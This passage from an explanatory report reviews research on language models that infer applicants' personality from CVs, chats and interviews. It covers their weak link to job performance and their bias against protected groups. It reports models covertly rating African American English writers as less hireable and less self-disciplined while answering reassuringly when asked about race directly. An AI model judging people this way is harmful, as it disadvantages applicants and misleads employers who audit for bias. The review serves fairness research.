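Agreement among the three models, measured by kappa, ranged from -.10 to .004, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa can be near 0 even when models usually give the same label, as they did on some traits. The models called nearly everyone open, conscientious and agreeable, and two of them called almost nobody neurotic. On conscientiousness, gpt-oss-20B labelled all 72 students "high" and GritLM labelled 68 of them that way, so the two agreed on 94% of students. Kappa corrects for chance, and raters who give almost everyone the same label would agree that often by chance. The models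 were consistent on these traits but couldn't tell the students apart, probably because people write CVs to look organised and pleasant.

The models disagreed most on extraversion. Each model labelled between 12 and 27 of the students "low", and their choices overlapped no more than chance would predict. A recruiter looking for outgoing candidates would get a different list by switching from one of these models to another.

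The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and are far weaker than the assistants recruiters use in late 2026. Koizumi and colleagues say that larger models might be more accurate. They also had to revise their instructions several times to get complete answers. The final version told the models not to refuse and not to rate anyone high on every trait or low on every trait. Different instructions could have produced different labels, which is another reason to doubt that two recruiters would get the same result.

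### Applications that AI has written or edited

Many applicants now use AI to write their applications. Of the 72 students, 28 had used it for a whole CV and 27 for a cover letter, and only 15 said they had never used it for job applications. Koizumi and colleagues therefore had a fourth model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rewrite each CV to suit an advertisement for a job the student wanted. The three original models then labelled the new versions.

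The labels for conscientiousness and agreeableness hardly changed, since nearly everyone was already "high". Extraversion changed most. Depending on the model, 31% to 39% of students got a different label after the rewrite, mostly from "high" to "low". gpt-oss-20B's accuracy on this trait fell from 63% to 44%. GritLM changed more than half of its labels for neuroticism, in both directions. Some of these changes may be random, and the researchers don't report how often a label changed when a model read the same CV twice.

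The researchers also asked the models to rate each student's fit for the job from 1 to 5. Rewriting usually raised the rating, though it lowered a few. GritLM and Llama gave almost every rewritten CV a 4 or 5. Many CVs went from the lowest rating to the highest, although the students' skills hadn't changed. If every applicant had their CV rewritten, the ratings would no longer distinguish between them.

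A larger study suggests that the change in extraversion wasn't just chance. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, used 2,348 essays by people who had also taken a personality questionnaire. They trained software to predict the writers' traits from the original essays, then tested it on versions that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 or Gemini had edited. The software's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from .658 on the originals to .602 on the edited versions. Random guessing scored .514, so editing removed about two-fifths of the software's advantage over guessing.

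The mistakes were also systematic. The software was more likely to class writers as open and agreeable, and less likely to class them as extraverted, after their text had been edited. Sourati and colleagues found similar results whether the instruction was to correct the grammar, rephrase the text or make it more formal. The effect on extraversion was the largest of the three, at about half a standard deviation. An applicant for a sales job who asked a chatbot to correct her grammar could therefore lose to an equally outgoing applicant who left his uncorrected.

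Some of the links between words and traits survived the editing. The correlation between neuroticism and negative-emotion words was .190 before editing and .199 afterwards. The link between openness and long words disappeared, perhaps because the models gave long words to everyone. The researchers also list as lost some links that were already very weak, such as the one between extraversion and pronouns, which went from .064 to .055. Such small changes mean little, and the overall drop in F1 is better evidence of the effect of editing. The editing models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at keeping a writer's style when asked to.

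A person reading an edited text usually can't tell which features are the writer's own. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite personal narratives, points out that a passage may still sound like the writer after a model has reshaped it. It adds that people may start to write differently because they expect AI to edit the result. Applicants can also change what they write, even without AI help, when they know that AI will assess it. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes research in which applicants emphasised their analytical side when they thought an AI was evaluating them, because they assumed that machines care about logic and not feelings. The researchers call this "the AI assessment effect".

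### What a standard interview repairs

Supporters of scoring applicants can answer much of this by pointing out that an employer could ignore CVs and LinkedIn profiles, ask every applicant the same questions in the same text box, and use one version of the model for the whole recruitment round. Sapia's chat interviews already work roughly like this. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues similarly adapted a behavioural interview, which asks about specific past events, for a chatbot and had software score the answers for personality.

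A single text box removes the problems with file types, LinkedIn addresses and mixed sources, which caused the worst results in the audit. Freezing the model prevents an update from changing scores halfway through. A frozen language model can still give different answers to the same text, but averaging several runs removes most of this variation. The lowest agreement that Zhu and colleagues found between repeated runs was .81. By a standard formula, the average of three such runs would have a reliability of about .93, although this accounts only for the model's randomness.

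Fixed questions help because the subject of an answer affects the score. The customer service applicant wrote about an angry customer, so her answer probably contains words about anger, which lower the agreeableness score in Yarkoni's formula. If everyone answers that question, all their scores fall by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If another applicant writes about a birthday party instead, the formula will lower her score relative to theirs because of the topic. The choice of questions also matters. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which describes a collection of recorded video interviews for testing software that infers personality, found that human observers' ratings were most reliable when based on answers to questions designed to bring out personality.

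A personality score may not mean the same thing when the interview questions change. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a candidate who describes organising a team project. The answer might count as evidence of extraversion in one interview and of conscientiousness in another, so models fitted to one interview don't carry over to the next. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting answers from an old interview to fit the new one and showing three language models the most relevant examples, along with human ratings. In tests of transfer between two collections of interviews, the average squared error was 44% lower in one direction and 17% lower in the other than with the best method that used no such examples. An employer that uses a single interview for one job avoids the problem, but it can't compare the scores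 with those from another employer's interview, or with its own after it changes the questions.

AI-written answers are harder to deal with, and freezing the model can make them a bigger problem. A model trained on answers people wrote unaided will keep scoring AI-edited answers by the old rules, as Sourati and colleagues' software did when its predictions got worse. An employer could retrain the model on recent answers, but then it would no longer be frozen, and a score of 71 this year might not mean the same as a 71 last year. Supervising the interviews instead would remove much of the convenience that made text interviews attractive.

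The employer can test whether its fixed interview is reliable enough by asking a few hundred people to take it twice, some weeks apart, with different questions of the same kind. It would then correlate the two sets of scores. With 200 people, it could estimate a reliability of .90 to within about .03. The .90 standard is demanding, and the questionnaire that Koizumi and colleagues used would miss it too, with internal consistency between .71 and .84. Still, a retest would show how much an applicant's score depends on which question she got.

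## Whether the scores predict job performance

An employer who scores an applicant's conscientiousness wants to know how well she will do the job. Most of the accuracy figures measure how closely scores inferred from text agree with a questionnaire, and that agreement helps the employer only as far as the questionnaire itself predicts job performance.

### How far conscientiousness predicts performance

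Of the Big Five traits, conscientiousness has the strongest link to job performance. Estimates of the link come from meta-analyses, which pool studies that compare employees' questionnaire scores with their supervisors' ratings. For more than two decades the usual figure was a correlation of .31, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to .19. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), puts it at .21.

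The revision comes from a change in how researchers correct the raw correlations. Sackett and colleagues correct for random error in supervisors' ratings, assuming a reliability of .60, which raises a raw correlation from .12 to .15. Earlier reviewers also corrected for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores differ little from one another, and the correlation with performance shrinks. The reviewers estimated this shrinkage from studies of applicants and applied the correction to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees hired on some other basis, so the range of their scores had hardly narrowed. Sackett and colleagues therefore left this correction out for personality tests.

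The other four traits correlate less strongly with job performance, from .11 for extraversion down to .06 for openness. The correlation for conscientiousness also varies a good deal between workplaces, and in about one in ten it is .02 or lower. Questionnaires that ask how people behave at work rather than in general predict performance somewhat better, with a correlation of .25.

### From text to trait to performance

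Suppose that a text-based score tells an employer about performance only through the trait that the questionnaire measures. The correlation between score and performance is then a product:

text with performance = text with questionnaire × questionnaire with performance

The scores that IBM's service gave people from their tweets had an average correlation of .33 with their questionnaire scores. Multiplying that by .21 gives .07. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that it accounts for, so a score like this would account for about half of 1% of the variation in job performance.

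Suppose 500 people, half of them capable, compete for 100 jobs, which is five times as many applicants and places as in the earlier example. Choosing at random would give about 50 good hires, and choosing the highest scorers would give about 54.

Better software would still predict job performance only weakly. Sapia's model, using applicants' own answers, correlated .41 with questionnaire scores for conscientiousness, and the Gemini chats in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* reached .42. Either figure implies a correlation with job performance of about .09. (Gemini's conscientiousness scores also resembled its own extraversion scores more than the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores, so it is less clear what they measured.) The best result for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, around .70, implies .15, and a program that copied the questionnaire perfectly would reach .21.

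All of this assumes that the score predicts performance only through the trait, which the correlations alone don't establish. If a score correlates at .33 with a questionnaire and the questionnaire correlates at .21 with performance, the correlation between the score and performance could in principle be anything from -.85 to .99. A vendor's score could predict performance very well while agreeing only modestly with questionnaires, but the vendor would need results from people doing the job to show it.

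### What observers see

The best reason to expect more than .07 is that a person's words may reveal things that her questionnaire answers do not. Ratings by people who know her have roughly double the validity of self-reports, so software trained to predict those ratings might do better. If coworkers' ratings correlated at .40 with performance, and the software's scores correlated at .40 with those ratings, the same multiplication would give .16.

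*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained to predict observers' ratings of personality with models trained to predict self-reports. The data came from mock video interviews with 1,073 online workers and students earning course credit, none of whom was applying for a job. Research students watched the videos and rated each speaker's personality, and most of the speakers also filled in a questionnaire about their own.

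The models trained on observer ratings were much more accurate. Their scores correlated with the observers' ratings at .40 on average, while the scores from the models trained on self-reports correlated with the self-reports at only .12. When the researchers applied the models to people who had answered different interview questions, the averages were .37 and .07. For conscientiousness, the models trained on self-reports had almost no accuracy even on the original questions (.01).

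The study doesn't show how well a transcript alone would do, because every model also used the speaker's voice and face. In the models trained on observer ratings, words carried 80% to 87% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, 54% for conscientiousness and 34% for extraversion, where loudness, speed of speech and smiling counted for more.

The observers were strangers, though, and may not have judged the speakers as a coworker would. Their ratings of conscientiousness correlated at only .09 with the speakers' own. They may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or they may have given higher ratings to people who spoke well. All three conscientiousness models gave higher scores for long answers and long words, and lower scores for words like "OK" and "yes".

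The study's outcomes, self-reported school grades and admission test scores, point toward the second explanation. Students who rated themselves as more conscientious had better high school grades (correlations of .22 and .25 in two samples) but no better scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admission test (-.01 and .06). The software's conscientiousness scores correlated less with high school grades (.09 to .21) and more with the verbal test (.10 to .19). So the software's conscientiousness scores seem to partly measure verbal skill. Verbal skill may well matter in a job, but an employer can test it directly.

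Together, the software's five scores added 2% to 3% to what the human ratings and questionnaires explained about high school grades. The gain for college grades was about as small and could have been due to chance. The scores also weren't very stable. When 99 students repeated the same interview about two weeks later, the models trained on observer ratings had an average retest correlation of .65 for conscientiousness and .23 for emotional stability.

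SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, notes in its summary that the study did not look at job performance and calls for research on real job applicants. Hickman and colleagues agree that employers need such evidence and say that without it these interviews will be open to legal challenge.

### Chatbots that interview people

*How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (2023), by Jinyan Fan of Auburn University and colleagues, used text alone. In it, 1,444 undergraduates chatted with a bot for 20 to 30 minutes and answered a 300-item questionnaire. The software's scores correlated with the questionnaire at .48 on average, which is high for this field. The scores distinguished less clearly between traits. Scores for different traits correlated at .35 on average, so students who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others.

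The outcome measures were stronger than in the video study because they didn't rely on students' self-reports. For 407 of the students, the researchers obtained grades from the university's records and asked peers how well the student had adjusted to college. They describe the scores' ability to predict these outcomes as "low", although in some analyses the scores added predictive power beyond the questionnaire's. Juji's *New Study* (2023), a press release from the company whose platform ran the chatbot, announced that the scores "Predict Human Performance Equal to or Better Than Traditional Assessments". Both descriptions can be true, since a score can match a questionnaire that is itself a weak predictor. But the study measured performance at college, and a recruiter who reads the headline could take it to mean performance at work.

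In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues designed a chatbot interview that was closer to a real job interview. They argue that employers shouldn't ask about a person's whole life, as earlier chatbots of this kind did. Their bot, also built on Juji's platform, asked 15 questions about past behaviour at work, three for each trait. The participants were 130 students and 88 working adults, none of them applicants. The language model Llama 3.1 scored each reply using descriptions of weak and strong answers. Its scores agreed well with those of trained human raters (.68 for the students and .73 for the working adults).

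Participants then reported on their own "organizational citizenship", which means helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires. For the students, the language model's scores for agreeableness and for conscientiousness each explained a further 4% of the differences in citizenship, beyond what the questionnaire explained. For the working adults, agreeableness and openness each added 8%. Participants also reported on their job performance, using three statements such as "I am very competent at what I do", and here the scores added nothing to what the questionnaire explained.

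The researchers ran 120 tests of this kind across six outcomes, two groups and two scoring methods. About six would succeed by chance, and at least 14 did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But the result may not reflect how people behave at work. A participant who tells the chatbot how she helped a new colleague is likely to tick the box for helping new colleagues a few minutes later, whether or not she really helped, because she is making the same claim both times.

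Supervisors' opinions would have been a better check, and part of the data could have provided them. To train one of their two scoring methods, Sylvara and colleagues also used interviews with 203 working adults in Switzerland, who had to give their supervisors' contact details so that the original researchers could collect ratings. In that earlier study, the human interviewers' personality ratings improved on predictions from questionnaires and a test of verbal ability. Sylvara and colleagues used the Swiss interviews only for training and did not test whether the software's scores matched the supervisors' ratings. People also spoke about 166 words per question to the Swiss interviewers but typed about 48 to the chatbot, so the software had less text to score from the chatbot interviews.

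### CVs from real applicants

The largest of these studies is the only one with real applicants. *Machine learning in recruiting* (Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used data from 8,313 people who had signed up with an Australian platform that places students in part-time jobs. Applicants uploaded a CV, wrote about 95 words on something they would like to learn, and answered a 20-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from models trained on both texts had an average correlation of .25 with the questionnaire scores, compared with .24 for models trained on the CV alone and .06 for a model given only the applicant's gender.

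A correlation of .25 is better than recruiters achieve. Grunenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters who read CVs could judge only extraversion better than chance, at .15. But .25 is lower than the figure for tweets, and using it in the multiplication gives a correlation with job performance of about .05.

The outcome here was vocational interests, which applicants had reported at sign-up by ticking fields from a list of eight, such as finance, design and programming. Of these applicants, 3,469 gave usable answers. The text-based scores correlated .14 on average with these choices, compared with .05 for the questionnaire, and had the stronger correlation in 90% of the 40 pairings of trait and interest.

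This is the clearest case of a text-based score doing better than the self-report it learned from. Grunenberg and colleagues suggest that the models filter out some of the questionnaire's noise, or that application texts bring out the side of personality that matters at work. A simpler possible explanation is that a CV usually names the applicant's degree and past jobs, and someone who studies accounting is likely to tick accounting as a field of interest. If accounting students also tend to describe themselves as introverted, a model will learn to associate accounting terms with introversion, and its introversion score will then predict an interest in accounting better than the questionnaire's introversion score does. The employer gains nothing from the model's score, because the applicant has already said what she studies and which fields she likes.

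Grunenberg and colleagues did not follow applicants into employment. They list the questions a follow-up study would have to answer, including whether applicants matched in this way get hired, perform better, and stay longer. They also advise against using the scores to make final decisions, and suggest managers could use them to choose interview questions instead.

### A study that followed people into the job

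Studies can compare predictions with how people later perform in the job. *Improving AI Hiring* summarises a field experiment by Marie-Pierre Dargnies, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler on loan officers at a microfinance company. They trained an algorithm to predict which officers would qualify for a bonus in their first year. It was right 65.1% of the time using only the company's demographic data, and 69.7% of the time when it also used the officers' answers about traits such as patience and willingness to take risks.

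The researchers then tested the algorithm on new hires. Applicants tried somewhat to look good, for example by reporting lower neuroticism, but the predictions held up. Among people still employed when the company decided on bonuses, those the algorithm chose were more likely to earn one than those managers chose, but the algorithm's overall advantage was marginal. The algorithm didn't read any text, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against text-based scores. A vendor could use a similar experiment to evaluate one.

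### Structured interviews and work samples

Employers already have methods with a much better record, such as the structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and is marked with the same guide, and the work sample, in which the applicant does a piece of the job. The table gives the correlations with job performance from Sackett and colleagues, along with the number of good hires in the example of 500 applicants for 100 places. The correlations for text-based scores are estimates from the multiplication above, which assumes that the scores predict performance only by measuring conscientiousness.

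| Method | Correlation with job performance | Good hires out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | 74 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 73 |
| Work sample | .33 | 69 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire about work | .25 | 64 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire, general | .21 | 62 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 61 |
| Text-based score, .70 with questionnaire | .15 | 58 |
| Text-based score, .42 with questionnaire | .09 | 55 |
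| Text-based score, .33 with questionnaire | .07 | 54 |
| Years of job experience | .07 | 54 |
| Drawing lots | 0 | 50 |

Sackett and colleagues observe that the best predictors of job performance are specific to the job, while general measures of personality and ability tend to do worse. If an applicant describes dealing with an angry customer, a structured interviewer marks what she did, such as whether she listened and solved the problem. Personality software scores her wording for conscientiousness, and the prediction then depends on that trait being related to customer service.

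The better methods have limits too. Job knowledge tests and work samples don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired. Structured interviews take staff time, so an employer with thousands of applicants might settle for a weaker method that costs almost nothing per person. How well these interviews predict performance also varies between workplaces, although the correlation is above .18 in nine out of ten.

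The comparison may also be unfair to newer tools. Many readers of Sackett and colleagues' revised figures asked how automatically scored video interviews and essays would compare, and the team replied in 2023 that it was waiting for enough studies to say. A text-based score proven to correlate .30 with job performance would belong near the work sample in the table, even if it agreed poorly with questionnaires.

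Some employers might use a text-based score alongside an interview. If the score correlates with performance at .07 and is uncorrelated with interview ratings, which is the most favourable case for adding it, the best combination of the two would correlate with performance at .43, compared with .42 for the interview alone.

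## How the scores can disadvantage protected groups

A personality score that barely predicts job performance can still determine who gets an interview, and it may disadvantage some groups of applicants. The software may associate a dialect with undesirable traits, or its scores may be affected by signs of a disability. It may infer gender or ethnicity from a person's vocabulary, or be less accurate for people unlike those in its training data. Any of these can lower a group's chances of being hired, even when the difference in average scores looks trivial.

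### How a small gap becomes unequal pass rates

US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths guideline, to spot adverse impact. They divide each group's pass rate by the highest pass rate of any group and treat a ratio below .80 as a warning sign.

Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the employer sets the cutoff so that the top fifth of the first group passes, about 12.7% of the second group passes. The ratio of the two pass rates is .63. Even a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations gives a ratio of .80. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that gap is 1.5 points, which no recruiter would notice from reading individual scores.

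Stricter cutoffs make the ratio worse. With the same gap of 0.3, the ratio is .76 if the top half of the first group passes and .52 if only the top twentieth does. Employers with thousands of applicants have the most reason both to buy automated scoring and to set a strict cutoff.

### Dialect and second-language English

African American English is a dialect with consistent grammatical rules, such as using "be" for something that happens habitually. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by it. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into Standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets from each variety. Without mentioning race, they had twelve versions of five models,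 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, complete sentences such as "A person who says ... tends to be". They then compared how likely each model was to choose particular adjectives for each variety of English.

The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When Hofmann and colleagues asked it about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". An employer who checks for prejudice by asking a model about Black applicants would therefore get a reassuring answer. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text full of errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

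The models were also less likely to link speakers of the dialect with any job, and least likely to link them with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. The jobs they linked most with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. According to the preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, how strongly the models linked a job with the dialect accounted for 19% of the differences in prestige between occupations.

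Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, partly to remove racism. The preprint compares GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. It rates how favourable the models' adjectives for each group were, on a scale from -2 to 2. The rating for African Americans rose from -0.22 to 1.05. The rating for speakers of the dialect was -1.15 before and -1.03 after, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against it.

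These models are old, and applicants don't write to employers as they tweet. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on texts more like job applications. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both standard and African American English, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each. All 19 models labelled the writer of the dialect version hireable less often, by 30 percentage points on average. Sixteen also labelled that writer self-disciplined less often, and the average gap across all 19 was 15 points. Self-discipline is part of conscientiousness, so a recruiter who asks a model for a conscientiousness score would probably get the same bias.

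Törnberg built the dialect texts by inserting features from a list, so they may contain more dialect than most real applications. An applicant who writes formally to employers would be penalized less. But the bias persists when the recruiter's prompt changes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found it both when models rated tweets one at a time and when they compared two. Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse for every model and trait, so a recruiter who adds such a note to reduce bias could increase it.

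One likely cause is the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research in which automatic quality and toxicity filters removed African American English disproportionately, leaving it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Another likely cause is the reward model, a program that grades a chatbot's draft answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often scored the standard version of a text higher, and that their scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English.

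People who speak English as a second language may face a similar penalty. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded mock interviews with 100 Indian students who reported professional fluency in English and 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland whose first language was English. They replaced names, cities and employers in the transcripts with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them for hireability and three other qualities. GPT-4o's hireability score would favour the UK speaker in about three out of four random pairings of an Indian and a UK transcript. The gap was still 0.44 points on a five-point scale after the researchers allowed for sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary and hedging words such as "maybe".

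Some of that gap may not be bias. The Indian speakers were all aged 18 to 23, while half the UK group was 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The speech recognition software may also have garbled some Indian accents. Rao and colleagues list both problems. A fairer comparison would match the speakers on age and experience.

Penalizing hedged answers may be one way the scores disadvantage protected groups, since people can hedge out of politeness as well as lack of confidence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested models on confident and hedged answers to the same ten interview questions, 20 times per model, and the models gave the hedged answers lower scores. In the real transcripts that Rao and colleagues used, though, the share of hedging words made no clear difference.

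### Disability and mental health

An employer that marks applicants down for neuroticism may be penalising symptoms of anxiety or depression, even if it only wants to know how they cope with pressure. If people with depression score one standard deviation higher than others on a neuroticism questionnaire, and the software's scores correlate at .25 with the questionnaire, their text-based scores would average about 0.25 standard deviations higher. A cutoff that rejects the highest-scoring 20% of other applicants would then reject about 28% of those with depression. Their pass rate would be 72% against 80%, a ratio of .90, which is well within the four-fifths guideline even though they would be about 40% more likely to be rejected.

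Dyslexic applicants may write less, and the models in the video interview study by Hickman and colleagues gave longer answers higher scores. A spelling checker corrects misspellings, but it doesn't make an answer longer. If scores correlate at .20 with length, and dyslexic applicants' answers are 0.75 standard deviations shorter, their scores will average 0.15 standard deviations lower. By the earlier arithmetic, that is enough to bring the pass ratio down to .80.

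Autistic applicants may have trouble with any test that treats sociable behaviour as a qualification. In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test in which candidates match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified people. It also raises concerns about the company's personality assessments and AI video interviews. These are allegations, and Emotify does not score writing. But a text-based score could have a similar effect if an autistic applicant answers a question literally and briefly and the software scores the lack of small talk as low extraversion or agreeableness.

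There is much less evidence for this route than for dialect. The studies of automated interviews in the next part compared scores by gender, age, looks and education, but not by disability. The figures above for depression and dyslexia are therefore illustrations of what could happen, not measurements.

### Gender, age and ethnicity

Men and women describe themselves differently on personality questionnaires, and trained observers also rate them differently. Software can reproduce or enlarge these differences. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, trained a model on mock interviews with 511 college students, using their words, voices and facial movements. At least three trained raters had scored each student. The raters scored women higher than men on conscientiousness by 0.34 standard deviations,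 and the model widened the gap to 0.61. They scored men higher on emotional stability by 0.36, and the model widened that gap to 0.66.

The researchers then simulated an employer who picks the top 10%. The employer would pick about 42 women and 9 men using the human ratings of conscientiousness, but about 47 women and 4 men using the model's scores, a ratio of .14. The model was not given the students' gender, but the researchers note that voice features often reveal it.

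A text-only test found a similar pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues scored interview transcripts from 685 people who had applied for a fictitious management traineeship, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a text model trained on the interviews. All three models gave women higher scores for extraversion and conscientiousness. *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) also reports that machine learning amplified gender differences in favour of women.

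A trained model can widen the gap between men and women partly because its scores vary less than the ratings it learned from. If the transcripts reveal gender, the model can still reproduce much of the average difference between the two groups. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, observers rated women about 0.20 points higher than men on conscientiousness, and the trained model scored women about 0.18 points higher. But a ranking depends on the gap relative to the spread of scores, and the standard deviation was 0.42 for the observers' ratings and only 0.26 for the model's scores. The gap therefore grew from 0.48 to 0.68 standard deviations.

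The table shows the pass ratios implied by the score gaps in both studies. These ratios assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the top fifth of the higher-scoring group passes.

| Score | Lower-scoring group | Gap in standard deviations | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, self-reports (Zhang and colleagues) | Men | 0.10 | .87 |
| Extraversion, GPT-3.5 | Men | 0.37 | .56 |
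| Extraversion, trained text model | Men | 0.44 | .50 |
| Conscientiousness, self-reports | Men | 0.42 | .52 |
| Conscientiousness, GPT-4 | Men | 0.40 | .54 |
| Conscientiousness, trained text model | Men | 0.68 | .32 |
| Emotional stability, human raters (Booth and colleagues) | Women | 0.36 | .57 |
| Emotional stability, model using words, voice and face | Women | 0.66 | .33 |

Even an accurate score can produce adverse impact. Women in the study by Zhang and colleagues described themselves as more conscientious than men did, so an employer who ranked people by those answers would favour women even without any software. Booth and colleagues use the example of height: a tape measure that finds men taller than women isn't biased. An employer who ranks applicants by height still has to justify doing so, and it would have little justification for using a text-based score that correlates with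 performance at around .07.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no link between age and the models' scores, with no correlation larger than .07 in size. The average participant was 31, however, so the study provides little evidence about people near retirement. The scores were slightly more strongly related to education, with correlations of up to .21 for the trained model's conscientiousness scores.

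A name that signals ethnicity can also affect a score. Törnberg put first names into 211 short biographies and changed nothing else. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Asian names sociable less often than people with white names, by 4 percentage points on average. Nearly every model called people with Black names self-disciplined less often, by 6 points. But all 19 rated people with Black and Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers had corrected the models on the most obvious test of racial bias in hiring but not on judgements of character. The name effects are far smaller than the dialect effects. When Rao and colleagues swapped names signalling caste and region in 50 Indian transcripts, GPT-4o's scores did not change significantly.

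### Less accurate scores for some groups

A score can have the same average in two groups and still be less accurate for one of them. The closest well-documented example concerns depression. HealthDay's *AI Model Can Predict Depression Severity From White People's Facebook Posts* (2024) describes a study in which Sunny Rai and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania analysed the posts of 868 matched Black and White people. More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among the White participants but not among the Black participants. Models that predicted depression from language worked relatively well for White people, but for Black people the correlation was only .132, according to HCPLive's *I-usage predicts depression severity in White but not Black individuals*.

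The usual remedy is to add more people from the missing group to the training data. But when Rai and colleagues trained a model only on Black participants' language, the correlation was .126, no better than before. Either the sample was too small or the words available to the model carry less information about depression in that group. If the words are less informative, more data of the same kind won't help much.

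Few studies have tested whether personality scores inferred from text are biased against protected groups. *Black and White Older Adults and Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality*, which uses 1,405 life-story interviews, reports significant differences by race and that only one earlier study had looked for bias between Black and White participants. In Booth and colleagues' study, the model's conscientiousness scores correlated with human ratings at .34 for women and .23 for men, but the study included fewer than 200 men, so the difference could be due to chance. The stability audit of Humantic AI found slightly lower reliability for non-native English speakers.

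Lower accuracy can hurt a group in two ways. If the model is calibrated, the group's scores bunch near the average, so few members reach a high cutoff. If two groups have the same average score but one has half the spread, a cutoff that passes 20% of the group with the wider spread passes under 5% of the other. If the software instead stretches the scores, for example by converting them to percentiles within each group, both groups pass at the same rate, but selection is less accurate in one of them. With a correlation of .13, about 25% of the people the software places in the top fifth are actually in the top fifth for the trait, compared with 35% at .33.

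### The case that software is fairer

Supporters of scoring can argue that it disadvantages protected groups less than some alternatives. Ability tests usually show larger racial gaps than personality questionnaires, and Sylvara and colleagues cite earlier research that personality inventories have low adverse impact. Scores from written text may share this advantage. In *Using natural language processing to increase prediction and reduce subgroup differences* (2023), scores based on what applicants wrote in their applications showed smaller racial gaps than mental ability tests and improved predictions of performance in job training. An employer who replaced an ability test with such a score could hire a more diverse group without any loss in quality.

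Automated interviews can also come close to equal pass rates. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports group gaps no larger than 0.14 standard deviations, along with an average correlation of .24 with work criteria across five organisations. At a top-fifth cutoff, a gap of 0.14 gives a pass-rate ratio of .82, just inside the guideline. At a top-tenth cutoff, the ratio would be .78. But those interviews scored competencies, the skills and behaviours a job needs, and the text study scored application answers, so neither result necessarily applies to an extraversion score inferred from a CV. Inferred scores can also widen gaps, as in the gender figures above, where a gap of 0.10 in people's own answers became 0.44 in the trained model's scores.

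People discriminate too. When researchers send out identical applications under different names, applicants with minority names get fewer replies. Hofmann and colleagues cite a study in which landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black or Chicano. Software that reads only a transcript is less influenced by looks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, observers' ratings of extraversion correlated at .25 with how attractive the person looked, compared with .12 for GPT-4's ratings. In Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Louis Hickman, who led the video interview study, says that software is also consistent, but that researchers still need to find out whether such interviews cause adverse impact.

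The consistency is a drawback when the judgement is wrong. An applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter can apply somewhere else and may meet a fair one. Törnberg found the same dialect gaps in models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so an applicant who loses points for dialect at one company would probably lose them at the next.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that software is easier to test than recruiters. A recruiter asked to read the same answer in two dialects a thousand times would notice the repetition, but anyone with access to a model can run that test in an afternoon. Researchers discovered most of the problems described here this way.

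### Reducing the gaps and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to lower the cutoff. With a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the ratio of the two groups' pass rates reaches .80 when about 60% of the higher-scoring group passes. The employer then has to interview far more people and loses much of the saving that justified the software.

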